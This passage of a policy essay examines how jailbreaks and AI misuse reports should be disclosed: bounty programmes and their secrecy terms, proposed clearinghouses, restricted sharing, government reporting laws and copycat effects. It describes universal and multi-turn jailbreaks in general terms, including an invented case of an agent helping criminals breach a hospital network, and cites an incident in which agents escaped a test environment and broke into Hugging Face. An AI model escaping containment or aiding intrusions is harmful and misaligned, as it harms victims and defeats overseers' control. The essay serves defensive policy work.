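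*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarises a 2025 proposal by 34 authors that addresses this. Reporters would fill in a standard form with the system, the time, a description of the flaw, a way to reproduce it and, for bad outputs, how often they appear. Developers would promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules. OpenAI has a cruder solution for one kind of jailbreak. To win its biological bounty, a jailbreak has to get answers to five questions chosen in advance. This gives a clear pass or fail, but doesn't assess a jailbreak that works on only four of them or on a different question.

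Cattell and colleagues propose that each developer publish an extended model card describing what its system is for and which known problems it does not expect to fix within a year. A reporter would submit inputs and outputs that contradict the card. If the developer rejected the report, the reporter could appeal to an independent panel, which could examine the developer's confidential data without making it public. The panel is the best part of the design, because when a vendor rejects a finding in ordinary disclosure, the reporter can usually only go public.

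The card is a weaker basis when the problem is misuse, because the developer writes it and may list jailbreaks among the things it cannot fix, which puts them outside the process. Cattell and colleagues give a sample entry like this for a language model that has no protections, and a company that shares Google's doubts about quick repairs would be tempted to write something similar. Cattell and colleagues also propose adding uses to the card once enough people adopt them, even if the developer didn't plan for them. This helps people who use a model in sensible but unexpected ways, but no developer will list fraud as a common use of its product.

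An advisory for ordinary software can list the unsafe versions, but a chatbot's developer can change the model or its filters at any time without telling anyone. After a repair, nobody outside the company can reproduce the original problem, so if the company ignored a finder's report, the finder may have no way to show that the report was correct. Most reporting forms record only the model's name, which isn't enough to identify the system. Developers consulted for *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) said that Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes and reaches people through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products.

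Cattell and colleagues propose that the reporting system keep the submitted samples and rerun them on later versions. That would give both sides a common record and show when a later update had undone a repair. It would also create a library of inputs that once worked and might work again, perhaps on somebody else's model. Software catalogues have struggled with such cases. When the security firm Skylight Cyber found a weakness in Cylance's AI malware detector, CERT/CC published a note about it, but the weakness never received a CVE number.

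### Too many owners

The process works best when one company owns the weakness, and a universal jailbreak often has several owners.

Longpre and Appel propose a Disclosure Coordination Center to handle this problem. It would pass each report to the developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies concerned, and to the public after a delay. For sensitive flaws, it would set the delay and handle requests to extend it. They acknowledge that early reporting is riskier for flaws that transfer between systems, because a leak from one recipient would endanger the others.

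FLARE-AI is an attempt to build part of this. Longpre and colleagues began by comparing 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by AI companies, security bodies and public databases. Only three allowed anonymous reports, while nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations. The forms had between seven and 53 fields. Only two asked whether the reporter had already published the flaw or was about to, although recipients said they needed this information to decide what to handle first. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect them. Many researchers did not know the reporting channels existed, and some posted jailbreaks on social media instead.

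They then consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and built a single form with up to 30 fields, six of them compulsory. The form first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing such material is a crime in many places, even as evidence, so FLARE-AI directs those reporters to the authorities instead of taking the report. It turns any other report into a standard machine-readable file, suggests recipients, and lets the reporter choose among dozens of developers, agencies and databases. So far this is mostly a plan. At its release in July, the demonstration version delivered reports to only a few organisations, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026).

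Longpre and colleagues warn that collecting flaws in one place creates a target for attackers who want to exploit the unrepaired ones, and that somebody could abuse the system for distributing reports. FLARE-AI therefore stores nothing centrally. Reporters create the file, download it and decide where it goes. This removes the single target, but a report sent to 12 organisations is only as safe as the least careful of them. Reporters could reduce the danger by sending a description of the flaw first, and the exact prompts only to developers who confirm that they need them, but this would give reporters more work, which FLARE-AI is supposed to prevent.

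British officials have gone less far. *From bugs to bypasses*, which the AI Security Institute wrote with the National Cyber Security Centre in September 2025, considers how well security practices fit AI safeguards. Professional Security reports that it covers Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programmes and Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programmes, and draws on the institute's experience of judging a public contest to break AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists the main advice. A developer should define clearly what counts as success, deal with known weaknesses before inviting reports, and make each report easy to track and reproduce, for instance with a unique identifier. Sorting reports could be expensive, and having a programme does not by itself make a model safer.

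The magazine's headline goes further than the proposals. The two agencies said more research was needed on how public such programmes should be and how to handle attacks that work on several companies' models. The case for publishing after a fix depends most on the answers to these two questions.

### What companies accept and what they forbid

*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting a weakness and only 18% mentioned AI in their policies. Of the eleven policies that specified whether jailbreaks were eligible, three accepted them. By contrast, nine out of ten accepted reports of model extraction, in which someone copies a company's model by questioning it. Companies seem more willing to hear about weaknesses that threaten their own property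 than about those that threaten other people.

Google explained its exclusion of jailbreaks by writing that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that a complete fix might be infeasible. Other companies excluded certain AI problems because they could not reproduce them reliably or patch them directly. The session argument makes sense in ordinary security, where the worry is that one customer will break into another's account, but it makes much less sense when a user asks for help with a weapon, because the victims are not using the product. The difficulty of reproducing and fixing these problems is a better reason to exclude them, and it follows from the missing test and the missing owner.

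According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. For biological and similar weapons, that route is a bounty programme, which pays people for finding weaknesses. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* opened applications in April 2026 and offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to pass its test. Its non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. In July, OpenAI (2026) made this an ongoing private programme and raised the reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and must sign the agreement if accepted.

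Anthropic began a similar, invitation-only programme in August 2024. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote its terms, which forbid participants from revealing jailbreaks without consent, "even resolved ones". They add that these agreements leave it unclear whether someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may tell the other companies.

A non-disclosure agreement can be reasonable, because the text of a working biological jailbreak, with the answers it produced, is as clear a data hazard as any in AI. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that agreements should cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but object to how much else the current ones cover. In their version, a researcher could describe the work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable period, and could inform governments and other affected developers at any time.

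Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 is close to this. It invites security researchers to submit what they find through HackerOne, a platform for such reports. Anyone may take part without an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have settled the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, whereas a finder can earn $50,000 from OpenAI but must stay silent. The two programmes cover different dangers, which may justify different rules on secrecy, but it is hard to see why researchers who are free to publish should go unpaid.

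### A clearinghouse, and an example with dates

In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed an independent clearinghouse for jailbreak reports. It would accept reports all year from users and researchers whose identity it had checked, and grade the jailbreaks by one public standard. It would notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo, and help the developers share fixes. After the embargo it would help the finder publish with credit, pay a bounty funded by the developers, and release statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long fixes took.

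Suppose that on March 1, 2027 a researcher finds a universal jailbreak that works on chatbots from four companies, A, B, C and D. If she goes to Company A's bounty programme, it admits her on March 15, she signs the agreement and submits the jailbreak the next day, and A fixes the problem on April 15. She cannot tell whether the agreement lets her inform the other companies, so she doesn't tell them. Company B notices the same method in its records on July 1, after criminals have started using it, and needs 30 days to fix it. C and D have still not noticed it by the end of August.

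Now suppose she goes to a clearinghouse on March 1. Its staff test the jailbreak on all four chatbots and notify the companies on March 8, with an embargo of 45 days. A and B repair it on April 7 and C on April 20. D does not answer. On April 22 the embargo ends, and the clearinghouse publishes the general class of the jailbreak, its effect and the four companies' responses. D, now under pressure, repairs its chatbot on May 6.

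| Company | Open until, with A's bounty | Days open | Open until, with a clearinghouse | Days open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | April 15 | 45 | April 7 | 37 |
| B | July 31 | 152 | April 7 | 37 |
| C | After August 31 | 183 | April 20 | 50 |
| D | After August 31 | 183 | May 6 | 66 |
| Total to August 31 | | 563 | | 190 |

In this invented example, Company A saves only eight days. Nearly all of the improvement comes from telling B, C and D, and none of it requires telling the public. Publication affects only D, where it does some harm as well as good. If the announcement made the jailbreak five times as dangerous on D's chatbot for the last 14 days, the clearinghouse total would rise to the equivalent of 246 days, still less than half of the bounty's. But if D could not repair the jailbreak at all, the fivefold danger would continue until the end of August, and the clearinghouse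 total would be 831, worse than the bounty's.

People who disclose software flaws accept this risk partly because customers can protect themselves. When CERT/CC publishes a weakness that a vendor has ignored, a hospital can switch off the product or block access to it. People whom a criminal might harm using D's chatbot have no similar defence, and most have never used the chatbot. Publishing after a missed deadline therefore puts pressure on D but protects almost no one else. The clearinghouse would do better to say only that D had an unrepaired universal jailbreak and had not responded, without naming even the class of method.

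Another difficulty is that the clearinghouse would depend on money from companies whose products it grades. It would also have to store the jailbreaks while it tested them, so Longpre and colleagues' warning about a central target applies to it more than to FLARE-AI. CERT/CC, which has already published a note on two jailbreaks that worked on several companies' models, has faced a similar risk for decades, though mostly with weaknesses that somebody can patch.

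### Embargoes that never end

The oldest objection to fixing first is that the fix may never come, as often happened when CERT promised in its early years to keep vulnerabilities secret. Jailbreak bounty contracts can require silence even after the fix, and only the company can end it. Under Anthropic's general bug bounty policy of May 2026, which directs jailbreak reports to a separate email address, researchers should not reveal even that a weakness exists until the company confirms in writing that they may. The policy supports researchers' right to publish but sets no deadline for that confirmation.

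Publication deadlines are standard, and AI companies already apply them to others. From January 2027, a software maker that receives a serious report from Anthropic can expect publication after 30 days, whether or not it has a patch. A researcher who reports a biological jailbreak to Anthropic, however, can expect no publication date. Anthropic can fairly reply that a recipe for a weapon is a different kind of secret from a software bug. That is a good reason to withhold the recipe permanently, but a poor one for withholding the fact that a safeguard failed and how long it took to repair.

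Project Zero has tried publicising weaknesses before releasing their details. Willis (2025) announced that within about a week of reporting a weakness, the team would publish the vendor's name, the product, the date of the report and the date the deadline would expire. It would withhold technical details and attack code until then. Willis called the notice "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". He expected it to draw some attention to unrepaired weaknesses, but thought this acceptable because people are no longer surprised that software has them. The notices were mainly meant to warn companies further down the supply chain that they would soon need to install a fix, but they also let anyone see how long a vendor took to produce one.

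The same notice would work for jailbreaks. It could say that a company received a report of a universal jailbreak on March 8 and had until April 22 to respond. Attackers would learn that the company's model had a jailbreak, which they probably assumed already, though a skilled attacker might try that model first. Governments and customers would learn when a repair was late. The text of the jailbreak could stay secret permanently, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave would allow, without hiding the company's record. The finder could not post such a notice under current bounty agreements, which also forbid disclosing that the jailbreak exists.

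## The case for sharing details only inside restricted circles

Some details in a misuse report stay useful to attackers even after the company fixes its model, so waiting for a fix does not make them safe to publish. If a chatbot has given someone working instructions for a nerve agent, the instructions still work after the company blocks the jailbreak. The text of a jailbreak that works on an open-weight model also stays dangerous. Supporters of restricted sharing would permanently keep such details out of public reports and give them only to people who can use them to prevent harm.

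Restricted sharing is easier because few people can act on the details of a jailbreak. Anyone who runs a piece of software may need to protect it, but only the developer can change a commercial chatbot's safeguards, and there are few leading developers. Meserole (2026), who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit for AI safety and security, told a congressional subcommittee in June that the forum had six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Even counting staff at the government laboratories that test safeguards, probably no more than a few hundred people could put the text of a biological jailbreak to good use.

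Wrongly withholding a detail is also easier to correct than wrongly publishing one, because a company can publish a withheld detail later but cannot undo publication. If a detail could help someone kill thousands of people, it seems sensible to err towards secrecy, even if most withheld details would have done no harm.

The argument for restricted sharing is much weaker for fraud. When criminals use a chatbot to write convincing messages that pretend to be from a bank, every customer of the bank can act on a report, and they need to know what the messages look like.

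### Labels for restricted reports

Computer security teams already have a convention for marking how widely a document may be shared, the *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, now in version 2.0. It comes from FIRST, an international association of security response teams. The sender puts one of four labels on the document, one of which has a stricter variant. The last column below lists a possible use for each label at an AI company.

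| Label | Who may see the information | Possible use in a misuse report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TLP:RED | The individual recipients and nobody else | The text of a biological jailbreak |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | The behaviour that gave the attackers' accounts away |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and the organisation's clients who need to know | Attack code that a security firm must look for on its clients' networks |
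| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels | The general class of a jailbreak that developers are still repairing |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | The public report |

A recipient who wants to share the information more widely needs the sender's explicit permission, and the sender may add restrictions. The GREEN label is too loose for anything that would help an attacker, because it allows sharing within a "community", which can be as broad as all the cybersecurity practitioners in a country. If the sender doesn't define the community, recipients should assume it means the cybersecurity community.

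The protocol relies on trust and contains no penalties, unlike the rules that protect Sensitive Security Information in aviation. FIRST describes it as a simple way to indicate who may see information, not a formal classification scheme. Its labels do not override freedom-of-information laws, so before a company sends a RED document to a public agency, it should check whether the law lets the agency keep the document secret.

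FIRST also seems to have designed the labels mainly to protect the organisations involved. It justifies RED and AMBER by risks to their privacy, reputation or operations. It mentions the risk that a reader will misuse the information only in its definition of CLEAR, which is for information with little or no such risk. An AI company that adopted the labels would have to add the risk to people outside those organisations, which is the main reason for restricting a misuse report.

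### Sharing between companies

The Frontier Model Forum started in July 2023 with a mandate to set up trusted channels for sharing safety information. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a year of work with the member firms' experts and lawyers on what the firms could share. All the members signed the information-sharing agreement in March 2025.

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers three kinds of information, according to *FMF Information Sharing* and a later update. The first is vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws, including jailbreaks. The second is threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate frontier models, and can include information about the people responsible. The third is capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. A scammer who asks for an ordinary business letter hasn't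 broken into or manipulated the model, so that kind of misuse seems to fall outside the agreement.

Member firms have used the channel to exchange security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. Longpre and colleagues, by contrast, found little evidence that developers shared flaw reports with competitors. Both could be right, since the Forum's exchanges are private and cover only six firms, but outsiders have no way to check. A contributor to the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* pointed out that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how the Forum enforces it, if it does.

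The same contributor guessed that company lawyers would approve sharing sensitive safety research with other laboratories more readily than publishing it, because sharing raises fewer public relations worries. If that is also true of jailbreaks, then without restricted circles, often nobody outside the company would learn anything, which is perhaps the best practical argument for them.

MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE catalogue, also maintains ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. In 2024 it added a way to share incidents privately. MITRE says anyone can submit an incident through a public website, but only a community of trusted contributors receives the data, with identifying details removed. Its announcement lists Intel, JPMorgan Chase Bank and Microsoft among the organisations involved, so the circle includes companies that use AI as well as companies that make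 it.

Each record can describe the AI components and the system affected, the users, the attacker and how somebody detected the incident. According to *Threat-Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Center for Threat-Informed Defense, 2024), published by the MITRE centre that built the scheme, the records follow STIX 2.1, an existing cybersecurity data format. A company can therefore feed them into tools it already has. For the following year, the centre planned to share anonymised incidents faster and add more material on malicious uses of AI in cyberattacks (Center for Threat-Informed Defense, 2025). An anonymised record still shows how the misuse worked, so protection depends mostly on choosing the trusted contributors well.

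*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a government-run version of restricted sharing for dual-use capabilities, which are things a model can do that pose a serious risk to public safety but may also help defenders. A company or researcher who found such a capability would report it to a coordinator inside the US government. The coordinator would pass important reports to "defenders", mainly government agencies organised by type of danger, but also AI companies and firms that rent out computing power. This would give the defenders as much time as possible to prepare before the public found out.

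In one of their two hypothetical cases, someone improves an open-source biological design tool, making it noticeably better at helping to design pathogens. No company can recall an open-source tool, so the problem has no fix and a repair deadline would be pointless. Early private warning would still let governments track the tool's progress and develop countermeasures. The useful response to a jailbreak of an open-weight model would also often happen outside the model, so the restricted circle would need to include the people responsible for that response, such as public health officials.

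### Sharing with governments

On June 30, 2026, the US government lifted the export controls that had led Anthropic to suspend its Claude Fable 5 model. That day, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic committed to notify "appropriate government counterparts" when it identifies significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse, and to share the new safeguards with them for testing. It also promised to give government partners its threat reports before publication.

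Advance copies give police and security agencies time to act before suspects read the report. Anthropic didn't specify how much time, or whether the government would receive more detail than the public. It promised the copies to the US government, which may not be the one that most needs them. In the Mexican case, the stolen records and exposed networks belonged to Mexican agencies. A government that reads the draft first may also ask for changes. This could be useful if officials spot a dangerous detail, but less useful if they want to remove something because it embarrasses them.

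Anthropic also promised to take part in the new federal clearinghouse, which President Trump ordered created on June 2, 2026. Section 2(d) of his order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes a voluntary collaboration with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to find and confirm software vulnerabilities and distribute patches. The White House (2026) announced in July that the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, had begun accepting vulnerabilities. It passes them on through a platform run by Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, the home of CERT/CC.

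Gold Eagle differs from the clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want because the order does not mention jailbreaks or misuse reports. Suppose an attacker uses a chatbot to find an unknown weakness in hospital software. The weakness belongs in Gold Eagle, but the account of who used the chatbot and how they got past its safeguards does not. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, advises companies to keep reporting active incidents through existing channels.

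At the end of July, K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) noted that the administration had not explained what confidentiality rules would apply to submissions. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown, but expected Gold Eagle to help organisations decide what to patch first.

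### Who may read a report that the law requires

*California SB 53* (State of California, 2025), a law on frontier models enacted in September 2025, has the most explicit secrecy rules. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public may also report incidents to the Office.

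These reports are exempt from California's public records law, so a journalist cannot obtain one through a records request. The Office or the Attorney General may send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after "strongly" considering the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. From January 1, 2027, the Office must produce a yearly summary for the legislature and the governor that anonymises and combines the incidents and leaves out anything that would compromise those interests.

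California's law protects incident reports but does not require them to include details of the attack. The required form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. A company could comply fully and still tell the state less about a jailbreak than it tells the public in a voluntary threat report.

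New York's RAISE Act originally set its own threshold of death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or a billion dollars in damage. The amended act adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident, as Sidhu and colleagues note. Illinois uses the same definition in its SB 315. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, criticise state laws that restrict what a state may pass on from companies' assessments of their internal models. In national security cases the federal government is usually the one able to act, and it can't use information that a state agency in Illinois isn't allowed to share.

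In the European Union, Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. They have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents. But according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July 27 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so Article 73 probably has little effect yet. Article 55 is more relevant to a company like OpenAI. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

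Article 78 requires the authorities to protect trade secrets and public and national security, among other interests, when handling the information they receive. Article 78(5) lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators in countries that have signed a confidentiality agreement. Arnold and Llerena want the US to use this provision, because European officials may soon hold incident reports that would help protect Americans.

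*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### What nobody has to report

Most misuse falls outside the American state laws, which seem to cover it only when a catastrophic risk has materialised. That means a single incident has caused more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight".

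The last condition is odd for misuse, because an incident seems to fall outside that category if a criminal closely supervises the AI system. The Mexican breach probably doesn't qualify because people directed it, and it may not have caused enough damage either. A breach that caused the same damage with the model running unsupervised would come closer to qualifying.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers seven areas of harm from December 2025 to August 2026, gives some idea of how much this leaves out. For four of them (influence operations, surveillance, conventional weapons and the copying of models), it is hard to imagine a case that would meet the definition. A scam might meet it, but only if a model committed theft without supervision and on an enormous scale. The blocked grant application for virus research caused no harm, so no American state law required anyone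 to report it.

These laws also don't cover a jailbreak that has not led to harm, however powerful it is, or a harmless one, such as a trick that makes a chatbot swear. California excludes the risk from information that a model outputs if it is available elsewhere in substantially similar form, so a jailbreak that extracts textbook chemistry would not count even after an accident. Requiring companies to report every such trick would waste officials' time, but it is a problem that the laws also leave out a universal biological jailbreak that a tester reports in private.

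Europe's definition of a serious incident is wider in that it includes infringements of obligations protecting fundamental rights, so a large theft of personal records might qualify even if no one was hurt. But a blocked attempt or a tester's jailbreak still would not count.

Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on what is likely to change a government's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour or a failure of safeguards, and would give agencies the power to ask for more. Their main example is an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI described the accident voluntarily, but they concluded that it arguably had no legal duty to report it.

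### Material that is illegal to send

Images of child sexual abuse are the extreme case for restricted sharing, because the law itself limits who may have them. In the United States, an online service that learns of apparent abuse material on its systems must report it to the CyberTipline, a national reporting centre, and nearly everyone else who knowingly possesses or sends such images breaks the law. A researcher who gets a model to produce one, saves it as proof and emails it to the developer may have committed two crimes, even though they were trying to help.

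The images belong only in the version of the report for the legally designated body, and no label or non-disclosure agreement changes that. In other versions, the company can still share the date, the model, the number of images, the general class of the jailbreak and whether a repair worked. The prompts need almost as much care as the images, since a reader could use them to make new images.

Technology companies have partly got round the problem by exchanging digital fingerprints of known images, which let a service recognise a copy without receiving the original. A newly generated image has no fingerprint on file, however, and the method doesn't work well for jailbreaks because rewording a prompt changes its fingerprint. A developer could instead send a competitor a filter trained to recognise the jailbreak. This would reveal less than sharing its text, though somebody who obtained the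 filter could practise evading it.

The CyberTipline's difficulties with managing reports are also a warning for other compulsory schemes. O'Brien and colleagues cite them when explaining why vague definitions are dangerous. A company that fears punishment for missing a case will report anything doubtful, and the few urgent reports get lost among the rest.

### One incident in four versions

In an invented case, Company A discovers on May 20, 2027 that criminals have used its AI agent to break into a hospital chain. They used a multi-turn jailbreak, which Company A labels J-14, to get the agent to help with intrusions over the course of a conversation. The agent wrote attack code and a plan for moving through the hospitals' network, and the criminals copied 400,000 patient records. Company A bans the accounts the same day and blocks J-14 on June 3. It writes four reports.

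| Reader and label | Contains | Leaves out | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital chain, May 20, AMBER | The plan, the code, the stolen passwords, the times of each intrusion | J-14's text, the attackers' identities | Staff must change passwords and check machines, but cannot repair an AI model |
| Government cybersecurity agency, May 21, AMBER+STRICT | Account and payment records, the hospital chain's name, samples of the code | J-14's text, patient records | Officials must find the attackers and warn other hospitals |
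| Other developers, May 22, AMBER+STRICT | J-14's text, how often it succeeds, the behaviour that exposed the accounts | The plan, the code, the hospital chain's name | They can test and repair their own models, but not the hospitals' network |
| Public, July 1, CLEAR | The dates, the type of victim, the number of records, J-14's label, class and effect, the time to repair | All prompts and outputs, identities, the behaviour that exposed the accounts | Patients and legislators need the scale, while imitators would want the rest |

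The order depends on who can still prevent harm, so the hospital chain comes first because the attackers may still be inside its network. If a government laboratory were to test the repair, Company A would send J-14's text to that team separately, under RED. Company A's lawyers would have to confirm that it could hand over customers' records and that the agency could legally refuse a public request for them.

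AMBER lets the hospital chain share its version of the report with its own clients, but the outside firm that looks after the hospitals' computers is a supplier. A strict reading of the label would stop the chain from showing the report to the people who must act on it. Company A should explicitly permit sharing with that firm in the message itself.

No recipient gets everything, so a leak by a hospital employee wouldn't expose J-14, and a leak by a developer wouldn't expose the hospitals' network plan. But this also means that no outsider can judge the whole incident. The other developers never see the code, so they can't tell how much the agent contributed, and the public has to trust Company A's account of the repair. Company A doesn't have to report the incident to California, because nobody died and people directed the attack. The hospital chain would have its own legal duties to its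 patients.

### Leaks

Every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. Suppose each organisation holding J-14 has a 2% chance of leaking it each year, independently of the others. With six organisations, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 11% (1 − 0.98^6). With 50, roughly the number that received Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, it is about 64%. The real figures are unknown, and people who work together do not leak independently, but the calculation shows why the details would probably become public over time if the circle grew much larger.

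Supporters can reply that a leak usually does no more harm than immediate full disclosure would have done, and that it comes later, when some developers have finished their repairs. Splitting the information between versions limits the damage further. This reply is weaker if nobody notices the leak, because attackers then have the jailbreak while developers outside the circle don't know it exists. For those developers and their users, that is worse than publication. A sharing agreement therefore needs a rule requiring the circle to warn everyone it left out as soon as it discovers a leak.

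### Outsiders

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum do not include SpaceXAI, makers of open-weight models in China, or the many firms that build products on another company's model. Independent testers, who find many of the jailbreaks, are also outside the forum. A tester who cannot see what others have reported may spend months rediscovering it, and analysts lose much of the information they need to learn from incidents.

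Arnold and Llerena think outside experts proved invaluable after the Hugging Face breach. Academics, sceptics, and employees of OpenAI and its competitors raised many of the best questions in public posts. Arnold and Llerena accept that information hazards are real but want these discussions to remain public where possible.

One reply is to admit more people by vetting them, as MITRE does with its trusted contributors. An independent tester could see the full record of an incident after passing an identity check and promising secrecy. That helps only if a neutral party does the vetting, since a developer choosing its own critics will tend to choose polite ones. Vetting also leaves out experts nobody thought to invite, who may notice what the insiders missed. The usual answer is to publish all the non-technical facts and restrict only the prompts and outputs, as in the fourth version of the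 invented report. Most of the Hugging Face discussion would still have been possible under this approach because it drew on public facts, although many of the unanswered questions were about the prompts and the test environment.

### Competition law

Competition authorities are wary of meetings where rival companies exchange information, because the companies may use them to coordinate prices or launches. The Frontier Model Forum's members worked with lawyers to set the scope of their agreement, and keeping it to technical safety matters presumably lowers the risk. Frontier Model Forum (2026) still called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage sharing between developers and with governments.

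In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share cyber threat indicators and defensive measures according to its rules. The law might cover J-14, because criminals used it to attack a computer network. The Act is a poor fit for a jailbreak that elicits help with a pathogen, although details of that kind of jailbreak most need to stay within a restricted circle.

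The protection also keeps expiring. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) reports that the law lapsed on September 30, 2025, returned on November 12, and lapsed again for several days after January 30, 2026. *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (Alger, 2026) reports that the House approved another extension in September, to December 11, 2026. A careful lawyer would hesitate to build a permanent exchange of jailbreaks on protection that Congress renews for a few months at a time. Supporters of restricted sharing can reply that Congress could easily fix this by making the law permanent and adding AI safeguards to it. Companies could also send their reports through a government body or an independent clearinghouse, so that rivals would have less reason to deal with each other directly.

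### Secrecy that suits the company

A company that decides for itself what is too dangerous to publish will sometimes label embarrassing details as dangerous. The Traffic Light Protocol allows information to be restricted to RED or AMBER when wider sharing could harm an organization's reputation. Restricted sharing also puts less pressure on a slow developer to fix problems than publication does, since the other members of the circle have embarrassing failures of their own and little reason to expose anyone else's.

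The private channel could still put some pressure on developers, because a government body that receives J-14 on May 22 and tests Company A's model a month later will know whether the repair worked. But the California form does not collect the information needed for such a test, and Anthropic's promise to share jailbreaks and safeguards with the US government is voluntary.

California has a better rule for other documents. Its law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and all frontier developers to publish a report with each new frontier model. Developers may remove passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the complete version for five years.

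Legislators could apply this rule to threat reports. Company A would state in its public version that it had removed the prompts and attack code for public safety. A regulator with the power to inspect the complete version could check that the company had removed nothing else. People who collect jailbreaks would learn from that statement only that the text of J-14 exists, which they could have guessed.

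## Whether published accounts produce copycats

Restricting misuse reports keeps a good deal of knowledge from outsiders, which is easier to justify if published accounts lead to copycats. An account can show readers that an act is possible, teach them the method, or make the act look like a way to get attention.

News of a successful attack shows what is possible, the prompts and outputs show how to do it, and a portrait of the attacker suggests that imitators will get attention too. These effects roughly match Bostrom's idea, data and template hazards. An editor can cut the prompts without much loss to the general reader but cannot leave out that the incident happened, so it matters which effect is strongest.

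Nobody appears to have measured any of this for reports of AI misuse. The best evidence comes from suicide, violent crime and software.

### Suicide reporting

Researchers have studied imitation longest and most carefully in cases of suicide. Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues (2020), in *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, reviewed 31 studies that compared the number of suicides before and after news coverage, and based their main results on the 20 with the lower risk of bias.

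In the weeks after the media reported a celebrity's suicide, total suicides rose by 13% (95% confidence interval 8% to 18%). When the media reported the method, deaths by the same method rose by 30% (18% to 44%). For suicide reporting in general, each additional article was associated with a rise of only 0.2%, which could easily be due to chance. Whether news of an act leads to more of it therefore seems to depend a lot on who did it and how prominent the story was.

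The 30% figure doesn't quite establish that readers learn the method, because the analysis did not compare stories that gave the method with stories about similar deaths that left it out. Some of the people who died may already have intended suicide and only changed their method. The method can't account for the whole rise in suicides either. If a quarter of all suicides involved the reported method, a 30% rise in those deaths would increase the total by 7.5%, well short of 13%. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues also concluded that something besides the method contributed.

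One possible explanation for copycat suicides is that people identify with the person who died. Total suicides rose by 17% after the deaths of entertainers and by 8% after those of other celebrities, though this gap may partly reflect how the studies chose their cases. *The Werther effect of celebrity suicides* (Ha and Yang, 2021) found a 16.4% rise in South Korea within a day of the reports, and people reacted more strongly to celebrities of their own gender. Most reports of AI misuse describe an anonymous group, which gives readers little to identify with unless a magazine later reveals who the attackers are.

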